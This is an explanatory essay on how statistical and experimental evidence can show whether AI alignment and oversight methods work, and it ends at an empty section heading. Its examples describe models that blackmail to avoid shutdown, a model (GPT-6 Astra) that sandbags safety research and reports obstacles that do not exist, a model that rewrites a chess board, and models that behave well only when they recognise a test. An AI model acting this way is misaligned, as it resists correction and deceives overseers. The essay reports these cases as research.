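# How evidence can settle whether an AI alignment or oversight method works

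## What is claimed when a method is said to work

An alignment method is a way of training or shaping an AI system so that it behaves as its developers and users intend. An oversight method is a way for people or other AI systems to check or supervise what an AI system does. The systems are mostly large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with other software. Developers rely on both kinds of method when deciding whether to release a model, and they publish test results as evidence that the methods work.

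In September 2026, executives of six large technology companies signed a voluntary document promising to monitor whether their AI systems follow human intentions and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that both the companies and the evaluators consider the science of evaluation far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Part of the difficulty is that "works" can mean several things, some much harder to show than others.

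### One method of each kind

A simple example of an alignment method comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its researchers found that models from across the industry sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers put the model in invented situations where it had a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it (blackmail, sabotage of research, framing someone for a crime), and counted how often it acted unethically. The rate fell from 22% to 15% after further training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and declined. It fell to about 3% when the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics.

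OpenAI's automatic code reviewer is an example of an oversight method. AI systems now write more code than people can thoroughly check, so Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues had a model do the checking (*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, 2025). The model reviews every proposed change to the company's internal code, and Trębacz (2025) reported in a talk of the same title that more than 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive.

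Neither number settles whether the method works. The 80% covers reactions to what the reviewer did. Nobody reacts to a flaw the reviewer missed until the flaw causes trouble, so the figure is not a detection rate, which is the share of real failures that a checker catches.

### A ladder of claims

Someone who reports that a method works may be making any of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

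1. The method lowers a measured failure on a test.
2. It lowers that failure in use.
3. It keeps the failure below a stated rate in use.
4. It goes on doing so against a system that could hide its failures.

Kutasov and colleagues' results show how much a model's behaviour on a test can differ from its behaviour in use. Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test, but not on automated audits that the researchers had kept separate from the training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had gone through this kind of training, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers then trained a model on conversations less like the test, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. This matched the best of the earlier results with about one twenty-eighth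 of the training text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. That is stronger evidence for an effect in use, because the model had not practised on the test's kind of problem, though the broader assessment is still a test.

A method that halves a failure may still leave an intolerable amount of it, and a failure rate means little unless its denominator is stated. One failure in 10,000 conversations comes to a hundred a day for a product that handles a million conversations daily.

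Claims about an oversight method can be ordered from weaker to stronger in the same way. For a code reviewer, the first claim is that it catches more flaws in a test set. The second is that it catches more in real code, and the third is that it misses no more than a stated share of them. The last is that it keeps to that share even when the system that wrote the code is deliberately trying to get flaws past the reviewer. OpenAI's reviewer and code writer are parts of the same Codex model, so they may share blind spots. The last claim would therefore need its own evidence, however many unintentional mistakes the reviewer catches.

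### From the model to the place where it is used

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, give a more exact account of what separates a test from use. They distinguish four levels at which people collect evidence:

- Model-level evidence concerns what training put into the model, above all its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output.
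- Response-level evidence concerns the answers a model gives to fixed inputs: whether they are true, or follow the instruction.
- Interaction-level evidence concerns conduct over many turns of conversation, such as asking about an unclear request or helping the user check an answer.
- Deployment-level evidence concerns the whole system at work in an organisation, with its policies and supervisors.

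Most benchmarks (published test sets for comparing models) provide evidence about individual responses, but people want to make claims about deployment. One paper expresses the difficulty as B = f(M, S, C), where the behaviour of the deployed system (B) depends on the model's weights (M), the scaffolding (S) and the context (C). Scaffolding is what developers build around the model, namely the standing instructions, memory, tools and user interface. Context is the users, the tasks and the people who oversee the work.

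Their example has two clinics using the same model. The first passes a doctor's question straight to the model and returns its first reply. The second wraps the model in scaffolding that makes it collect the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. When a doctor asks about a drug interaction, the first system answers the question as asked, while the second points out the missing information and makes no recommendation until someone supplies it. Since M is the same in both clinics, any test of M alone must give the same result for each. But the systems behave differently, so the test cannot identify B unless S and C are held fixed or happen not to matter.

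Vishwarupe and colleagues ran a small experiment on whether scaffolding changes how well a system helps a user check its answers. They tested three models under four kinds of scaffolding and collected 180 transcripts. Coders who did not know which scaffolding had been used scored this help from 0 to 2. An explicit instruction to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four kinds. Because the effect of scaffolding depends on the model, one cannot apply a standard correction for it.

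The experiment covers a property that the authors drew from research on human–computer interaction, and they grant that another tradition would have produced a different scoring scheme. Helping users check answers is also quite different from blackmail or sabotage. The authors address two practical objections. The first is that response-level tests are the only kind that laboratories can run at scale and compare with one another. They accept the need for comparison and propose holding the scaffolding fixed across models, which seems a fair answer as long as that scaffolding resembles something people use. The second is that companies already measure their products directly. But clicks, retention and completed tasks measure the company's goals, and a user who cannot check an answer may still click.

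Even allowing for the objections, a result applies only to the combination of M, S and C that produced it. If the same weights get new tools or new users, the claim needs new support. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, described the same problem to NPR, saying that each step from a model to a system, and then to several systems acting together, adds sources of variation to the result.

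### What would differ, and by how much

People can accept all the same test results and still disagree about whether a model is "really" aligned. The American pragmatists had a rule for such disputes. Charles Peirce argued in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) that our conception of a thing consists wholly in our conception of its practical effects. William James concluded in the lecture *What Pragmatism Means* (1907) that in a serious dispute, it must make some practical difference which side is right. His example was a quarrel among campers over whether a man circling a tree goes round a squirrel that always keeps the trunk between them. The quarrel ended once they said what they meant by "round". By the same rule, a developer who thinks training removed a fault and a critic who thinks it only taught the model to pass the tests should each name an observation that they expect and the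 other does not. Peirce also counted effects under improbable circumstances, which matters here because some faults may appear only then.

The likelihood ratio measures such a difference by dividing the probability of a result if the method works by the probability of the same result if it does not. Multiplying the prior odds that the method works by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the result.

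Suppose an evaluator thinks a method has a 50% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 1, and the model then passes a test. If a pass is 99% likely when the method works and 90% likely when it does not, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1, and belief rises to about 52%. If a pass is only 5% likely when the method does not work, the ratio is 19.8 and belief rises to about 95%. On the first test, a failure is 1% likely if the method works and 10% likely if it does not, so a failure lowers belief from 50% to about 9%. Failing that test is therefore strong evidence against a method, but passing it is hardly any evidence for the method, because nine in ten bad methods would pass too.

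The same arithmetic applies to red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Developers often report how frequently the attacks succeed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows why that rate is not enough on its own. If a style of attack succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones, a failed attack is nine times as probable with a safe model. If it succeeds 90% of the time against both, a failed attack is not evidence either way. These rates are invented for illustration, but the same reasoning applies to any test.

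Real rates are hard to obtain. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to do severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers never intended. For each piece of evidence, they asked whether it was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They gave no numbers because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the two reviewers who did the exercise found the process more useful than its output. Their verbal grades still illustrate that a likelihood ratio depends on the claim as well as the result. DeepMind's stealth tests moderately supported the claim that the model did not robustly show top human-level stealth on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that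 it lacked such stealth in deployment.

### Three obstacles

It is hard to estimate the probability that a method that does not work will still pass a test. Three features of AI failures tend to raise this probability.

Some failures are so rare that a test of a few hundred prompts is unlikely to reveal them. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts and two models, one of which gives harmful answers half as often as the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a result with no harmful answers is almost 14 times as probable from the better model, enough to raise a 50% belief that the tested model is the better one to 93%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result raises that belief only to 56%. At one in 100,000 and half that, it stays at 50% to the nearest whole number. A test without failures does put an upper bound on the failure rate, but for the rarest harms the bound from a test of ordinary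 size is far too loose to be useful.

Other failures appear only after hours of work, or after the world has changed from the conditions of the test. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that some OpenAI staff, given access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods, encountered failures that the company's tests before deployment had not captured. The company paused access and built new tests based on what it had seen. Its models had turned out to be worse at remembering instructions over long runs, which a short test would not reveal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions reliance on outdated information as another problem that may surface only in real use. If a test ends before the failure would begin, a pass is about equally likely whether or not the method works.

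A system may also hide its failures, for instance by behaving well when it recognises a test. Larger samples then help much less. Ten independent passes on the weak test above would raise belief from 50% to about 72%, but the passes are not independent if the model adopts one policy whenever it infers a test. Kaur points out that such a policy limits what any number of trials can reveal. Training on material close to a test can also hide failures unintentionally, by removing the symptom that the test was built to detect. Researchers disagree about how much deliberate hiding happens now. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that evaluators are losing the ability to assess models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of the research group Redwood Research told NPR there was "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit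 of any very long-term goal. The two statements are compatible, since a model might recognise a test without having any long-term reason to exploit it.

Different kinds of evidence address different obstacles.

| Kind of evidence | What people do | Obstacle it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics on a record without failures | Count the trials and calculate the highest failure rate they still allow | Rare failures |
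| Fixed behavioural tests | Score a model's responses to set tasks | None of the three; they measure common failures |
| Searches checked with planted faults | Train a known flaw into a model and see whether auditors find it | Hidden failures |
| Experiments with weaker judges | Have a weaker judge assess a stronger system on questions with known answers | Hidden failures, where the judge cannot spot the error unaided |
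| Forecasts of behaviour after release | Run an unreleased model on real past conversations, then compare forecast and outcome | Rare failures, and the gap between test and use |
| Monitoring in use | Review a system's activity for signs of misbehaviour | Delayed failures |
| Incidents | Investigate failures that have already happened | Delayed and rare failures |
| Safety cases and outside review | Set out the whole argument so that others can attack it | All three, by showing where evidence is missing |

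## What a record without failures can show

Suppose a model answers 10,000 test prompts and none of the answers is harmful. Its failure rate may be zero, or it may be too low for a failure to have appeared in 10,000 prompts. Statistical methods can't distinguish these cases, but they can give the highest failure rate at which a clean record would still be unsurprising.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the system fails on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

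(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a method with a true failure rate above 3/n would fail at least once in n tests more than 95% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below 3/n also depends on what one believed before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

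For 10,000 clean trials the bound is 3 in 10,000, so a product used a million times a day could fail 300 times a day without contradicting the test. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean trials and still allows one failure a day. Lowering it to one failure a year would take more than a billion clean trials. A single failure in n trials raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so testers would then need about 4.7 million trials to reach one in a million.

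The number of independent trials is easy to overstate. Suppose testers write 100 prompts and reword each of them 100 times. If the rewordings of a prompt nearly always pass or fail together, the test is closer to 100 trials than to 10,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.03%. If the people or programs that grade the answers recognise only half of the real failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. The trials must also resemble real use, since even a million easy prompts can't bound the rate of failures that only hard prompts provoke.

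### Aircraft and driverless cars

Engineers who worked on aircraft software faced the same problem decades ago. Regulators wanted the most critical flight systems to fail less than about once in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) asked how far failure-free testing could support such a claim. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant average rate, that testing matches real use, and that testers notice every failure. If nothing else is known about the system, then after a failure-free test it has only an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. An even chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other kinds of evidence, such as the quality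 of the development process, and thought that none of it could make up for so large a shortfall in testing.

Testing many copies at once saves time. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993) calculated how much it helps when the target is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy would take about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies side by side would still take over a century. Butler and Finelli too assumed a constant failure rate, which lets testers add up the hours of separate copies.

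Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. The calculation treats every mile as an independent trial of a car that never changes, but developers would surely change the software many times during the test.

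Running three million short conversations with a language model is practical, unlike flying for 100,000 years. But running many copies helps only with failures that are as likely in the first hour as in any later one. If a fault appears only after 20 hours of continuous work, three million one-hour runs would contain no example of it, however common it was in longer runs. For this fault, n is the number of runs that lasted long enough, and 300 clean runs of 24 hours each give a bound of 1% per day-long run. OpenAI staff met failures of this general kind in a long-running model before the company had tests for them. Other failures appear late because the world has changed since the test, and running more copies today cannot sample next year's conditions.

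A change to the model or its scaffolding also resets the trial count to zero, unless the developers have a good reason to think the old trials still apply.

### Forecasting from near misses

Scoring each trial as pass or fail throws away information. A prompt that nearly produced a harmful answer counts as a pass, and so does one that came nowhere near. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the near misses to predict failures that have not yet happened. Their method has four steps:

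1. Take m test queries and measure the elicitation probability p of each one. This is the probability that an answer sampled from the model shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, p is 0.001, though a single try would almost certainly have recorded a pass.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p). The score rises with p. With natural logarithms it is about −1.9 for a probability of one in 1,000, −1.5 for one in 100 and 0.4 for one in two.
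3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, work out the share of queries that scored at least as high, which is 1/m for the top score, 2/m for the next and so on. Plot the logarithm of this share against the score and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use. Read off the score at that point and convert it back into a probability.

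In an invented example with 1,000 test queries, the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻³ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁴, with the others on the line between them. The top 1% of queries therefore begins at 10⁻⁴ and the top 0.1% at 10⁻³. On this scale, a straight line means every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 3/4. The exponent goes from −4 at 100 queries to −3 at 1,000, −2.25 at 10,000 and about −1.7 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries is therefore forecast to elicit the behaviour about 2% of the time, twenty times as often as the worst query in the test.

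The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of random quantity, the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three distributions. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, in whose upper tail the logarithm of the share above a given value falls in a straight line as that value rises. Jones and colleagues expected a Gumbel distribution, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, but they did not prove that one must appear.

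The researchers tested the method mainly on dangerous chemistry and biology. For each of 19 substances, a model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out instructions. The researchers then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. A baseline that fitted a log-normal model to all the test queries, instead of only the most extreme ones, underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they falsely reassure developers.

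The average error is less encouraging, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least about 3,000. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence, such as a statement about making chlorine gas, because researchers can calculate this without sampling thousands of answers. A smaller experiment sampled answers and searched them for a keyword that signalled the behaviour. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would elicit the behaviour more than half the time.

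Jones and colleagues also used the method on misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for a model and gave it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the worst-case probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. They warn that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in open-ended work.

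The same measurements can be used to forecast total risk, which may be high even if no single query looks dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

All of this assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries, and by at most three orders of magnitude. Attackers change their approach when one fails, and users find new uses for a model. Developers can make tests more like real use by drawing on past traffic, as in deployment simulation, where an unreleased model responds to real past conversations, but that traffic can't include uses people think of later.

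### Estimating a risk without finding a failure

Some faults might leave no near misses to extrapolate from. A model trained to misbehave only when it sees a certain password could treat every other query normally, and then the ten highest scores would carry no information about the password. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that an ordinary sample will nearly always contain zero failures whether the true probability of failure is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰, so a clean sample does not help either.

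One remedy is importance sampling. Researchers draw inputs from a different distribution in which failures are more common, then weight each failure by how much rarer its input would be in the original distribution. If an input is a million times as common in the altered distribution, each failure it causes counts as one millionth of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the idea to a model's answers instead of its inputs. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight the results to estimate how often the original model would give harmful answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes this kind of work as needing far fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

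Importance sampling still has to find some failures, which is not always practical. In Wu and Hilton's example, a cryptographic hash function turns any input into a scrambled string, and nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string. Yet the probability of that string is easy to estimate, because the outputs behave as if they were random.

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) sets out a research programme that aims to do something similar for neural networks. It comes from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment. The center's researchers want to estimate the probability of a catastrophic action from the network's structure, without having to find an input that causes one. In their simplest example, an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once. If each is active on 1% of inputs and they are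 independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling.

A fuller version follows the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes an input. The researchers describe the first layer's activations with a simple distribution, calculate how the next layer would transform it, and approximate the result with another simple distribution. They repeat this through the last layer, then use the final distribution to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

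They also explain how this can go badly wrong. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the two answers agree. The answers always agree, but an estimate that handles each layer separately treats them as unrelated coin flips and puts the chance of agreement at 50%. The researchers consider the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed for this and other reasons, and they reported that their methods had not yet beaten importance sampling. They also lack a detector that reliably identifies catastrophic actions, and without one it is unclear what probability to estimate.

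Wu and Hilton ran the first experiments on language models, using tiny ones with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often each model would choose a particular next token (a word or piece of a word) when fed random text of a given kind. They found the true probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running each model about four billion times, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. Two methods that searched for inputs did best, followed by one that extrapolated from activations. The third method split each activation into two parts and recombined parts from different runs as if they were independent, which turned 65,000 samples into about four billion artificial ones.

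That ranking depended on Wu and Hilton adjusting each method's estimates before scoring, using a formula fitted to the known true probabilities. They did this partly because the search methods often returned exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice. They compared the raw estimates on the same set of problems and added a new method, which breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. A one-in-a-billion event might consist of nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage has happened.

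Without the correction, the search methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest events, while the recombining method's estimates were too high. The new method was less biased, but its errors varied more from one token to another. Which method is best depends on how much harm an error would do. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the older method could score better because it tended to overestimate. Such a penalty is probably right for a catastrophic risk, where an estimate of zero is the worst result because it looks like proof of safety.

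Researchers funded through the Alignment Research Center have since developed a method that beats sampling outright, though only in an easier setting. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports proofs and experiments for simple networks with many units in each layer and random weights. Because these networks have learned nothing, their activations are much easier to describe than those of a trained model, where a dangerous tendency would have come from training. So the structural approach has worked on untrained networks and on single tokens from very small language models, both of which are far simpler than the conduct of a deployed system over hours of work.

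### Why safeguards do not simply multiply

Even if no test can show that a single safeguard fails less than once in a million times, several weaker safeguards together might reach that rate. Suppose a developer has three layers of protection and each misses 1% of dangerous cases. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same case with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

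Now suppose that a single cause defeats all three layers in one case in 1,000. An unfamiliar language might do this if the layers rely on models trained on the same text. Each layer still misses 1% overall, so testing the layers separately gives the same results as before. But the combined miss rate is now about one in 1,000, a thousand times higher than before, even though the shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each layer's misses. If we know only that each layer misses 1%, the combined rate could be anywhere from zero to 1%.

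To find the combined rate directly, testers have to run the same dangerous cases through all the layers at once. The rule of three applies again, so to bound the rate at one in a million they need three million dangerous cases, every one of them caught by at least one layer. Butler and Finelli raised the same difficulty about aircraft computers that run several versions of a program in case one is wrong. Showing that the versions fail independently takes about as much testing as showing directly that the whole system is reliable.

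Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked which alignment techniques are likely to fail together. They compared seven techniques on seven conditions that might defeat them:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, in money or in lost performance.
- **Capability:** AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
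- **Deception:** models begin pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to defeat the checks on them.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- **Checking:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** what a model learned in alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

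| Technique | How it works | Conditions marked as defeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, checking, generalisation |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | A model rates the answers by written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor's judgements train a stronger model | The same six as for AI feedback |
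| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, checking, generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
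| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker AI systems, and a stronger one learns from the result | Cost, generalisation |

The three techniques that fit most easily into current training share nearly all their weaknesses, so combining them adds less protection than their number suggests. Dangerous generalisation is a weakness of six of the seven techniques. Dung and Mai recommend more work on combining debate with representation engineering, because they rate at least one of the two as not vulnerable to each failure condition in their table except generalisation.

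They call the analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument instead of measurement. Some entries in the table are also open to dispute. For example, it marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, while the text describes it as possibly prone to both. More importantly, the marks don't show how likely a failure is. A weakness that two techniques share might almost never matter, or it might defeat both every time, even if it is the only one they share. The comparison can suggest which failures to test for jointly, but nobody can work out a combined failure rate from it. It also leaves out monitoring and testing, so it does not address whether a monitor would miss the failures that training left behind.

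### If the system behaves differently when observed

Every method so far, including the joint test of several safeguards, uses behaviour that researchers can examine to predict behaviour in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make that prediction unreliable. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and mistakes one test in 1,000 for real use. Only about 3,000 of three million clean trials then show how it behaves in use, and the bound on its failure rate is one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. If the model recognises every test, the trials give no bound. Jones and colleagues' scores have the same weakness, because they would measure how readily the model misbehaves when it knows it is being tested.

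The Alignment Research Center's programme partly aims to get round this problem. A deceptive system would probably misjudge its situation now and then, so its probability of catastrophic action during testing should be slightly higher than a harmless system's. A good enough estimate of this probability could detect the difference even if testers never saw such a mistake. But the estimate depends on a distribution of inputs that people have to specify. A system might wait for an input that it expects in use but that testers can't produce, such as the solution to an unsolved cryptographic puzzle. The center's researchers accept that their methods would miss such a case unless the estimate drew on everything the system knew about what it would encounter.

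## Fixed behavioural tests and models that recognise them

Most published figures about alignment come from behavioural tests, which are fixed sets of tasks with stated criteria for scoring a model's responses. Developers usually call them evaluations, or evals. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company often builds a test after finding a failure in one model, then runs it on later models to see whether the failure has become rarer or come back. The company's tests of GPT-6.2 check whether agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) bypass explicit restrictions, conceal obstacles from users, expose sensitive data or obey unauthorised requests from other agents.

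### What a fair test needs

In one typical test, testers give a model an impossible programming task and record whether it submits the work as finished. Deciding whether a false report is a lie or an honest mistake takes judgement, so testers often have a second language model decide, using a written scoring guide. If the grader counts mistakes as lies, the test measures competence as well as honesty.

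The tasks must also leave room for a model's score to change. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared training methods on public tests. They accepted a test only if the untrained model scored between 5% and 90% on it. A model that scores above 90% has little room to improve, and one that scores near zero may lack a skill that alignment training would not supply. They also read about 25 examples and 25 responses from each test before using it.

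Even with good tasks and a good grader, a single score is poor evidence about a method. The testers should say beforehand which result would count against the method, and keep some tasks hidden from its developers. They also need a control, which is the same test without the thing whose effect they want to measure.

*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes an account of a recent case at OpenAI. Researchers there noticed that the company's model GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist when it worked on safety research. Safety research might have been harder than the model's other work. To control for difficulty, the researchers wrote matched coding tasks and described them either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden scoring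 items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as work on making models more capable.

Because the tasks matched, difficulty could not explain the gap, but the control did not show why the model underperformed. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggested that the model judged the tasks suspicious but avoided refusing openly. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which is consistent with his suggestion but does not prove it.

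### The chimpanzee comparison

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, think that many studies of scheming lack this kind of control. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that a system's developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, they compare the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The trainers noted the apes' most impressive signs without working out how often such signs would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace documented every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and only repeated a request for an orange.

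Summerfield and colleagues object that research on scheming leans on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and controls, has little theory behind it, and describes its results in exaggerated terms. In one such anecdote, GPT-4 supposedly tricked a TaskRabbit worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf.

Summerfield and colleagues' example of a weak control is an experiment on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. That result is just as likely if models merely follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also criticise the grading in a study of cheating at chess. The study counted some unexpected moves as hacking because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also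 have been playing badly. They accept the study's main finding about o3, an OpenAI model that tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

They also suspect that the stories are much of what makes the results seem alarming. Suppose testers tell a model to reach its goal at all costs and also to shut itself down. If it sometimes ignores the shutdown command, the result sounds like a struggle for survival. But a model with conflicting instructions about which of two desserts to recommend might be just as inconsistent, and nobody would worry. Running both versions would show how much of the result comes from the conflicting instructions and how much from the prospect of being shut down.

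Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* collected replies from people who build these tests. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research felt the critics had lumped his work in with weaker studies. His experiment compared models that had reason to think their answers would affect their training with models that did not, and the institute's researchers had themselves credited it with a strong control. Sören Mindermann, a co-author of Anthropic's blackmail study, said the criticisms applied less widely than a quick reading would suggest. He agreed that machine learning researchers needed better training in experimental design, but thought fast, less rigorous exploration would remain necessary because the models change quickly.

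Aengus Lynch, who led the blackmail study, defended the extreme scenario as a deliberate demonstration. When the model found a harmless alternative to blackmail, such as emailing the chief executive, the researchers removed it by writing into the scenario that he was on a plane. The model could still have accepted being replaced.

Lynch's defence works for the claim that a model is capable of blackmail, since one clear example is enough to establish that. But the scenario can't show how often blackmail would happen, because the rate depends on how many alternatives the researchers removed. The same limit applies to reassuring results, such as the near-zero blackmail rate that Kutasov and colleagues reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5. José Orallo, who studies evaluation at Cambridge, told Transformer that the right questions are how likely a behaviour is, what makes it likelier and by what mechanism.

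### Training on the test

Training a model to pass a test can destroy the test's value as evidence, because bad models may then pass as often as good ones.

Suppose one training run in five produces an aligned model, and 90% of aligned models and 20% of misaligned ones pass a test. Of 100 models, 18 aligned and 16 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 53% chance of being aligned. Now suppose the developers include the test in training and adjust every model until it passes. If the easiest way to make a misaligned model pass is to hide the fault, all 80 misaligned models pass along with the 20 aligned ones. A model that passes then has a 20% chance of being aligned, the same as before the test.

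They could instead use the test for validation, holding it back until training is over, discarding any model that fails and starting again with a different method. No model has been trained to pass the test, so one that passes still has a 53% chance of being aligned, even after many discarded attempts.

That calculation treats the attempts as independent. If alignment is so hard that none of the available methods works, a misaligned model would still pass one time in five, and the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts would be 89%. A long run of failures before the first pass is therefore a reason to doubt the whole list of methods, and developers should report it with the pass.

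Real developers also use earlier scores to choose their next attempt, trying something similar to what did best rather than picking at random. This is a slow way of training on the test. The effect grows with the number of attempts and with how much developers learn from each score, so validation becomes less useful gradually.

Choosing the best of many scores causes a second problem, even if no model hides anything. Suppose 150 equally good methods, each with a true pass rate of 50%, are scored on tests of 200 questions. If their errors are independent, the highest-scoring method will appear about nine points better than it is. Retesting it on new questions removes this bias because it is unlikely to be as lucky again.

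### Automated researchers and held-out tests

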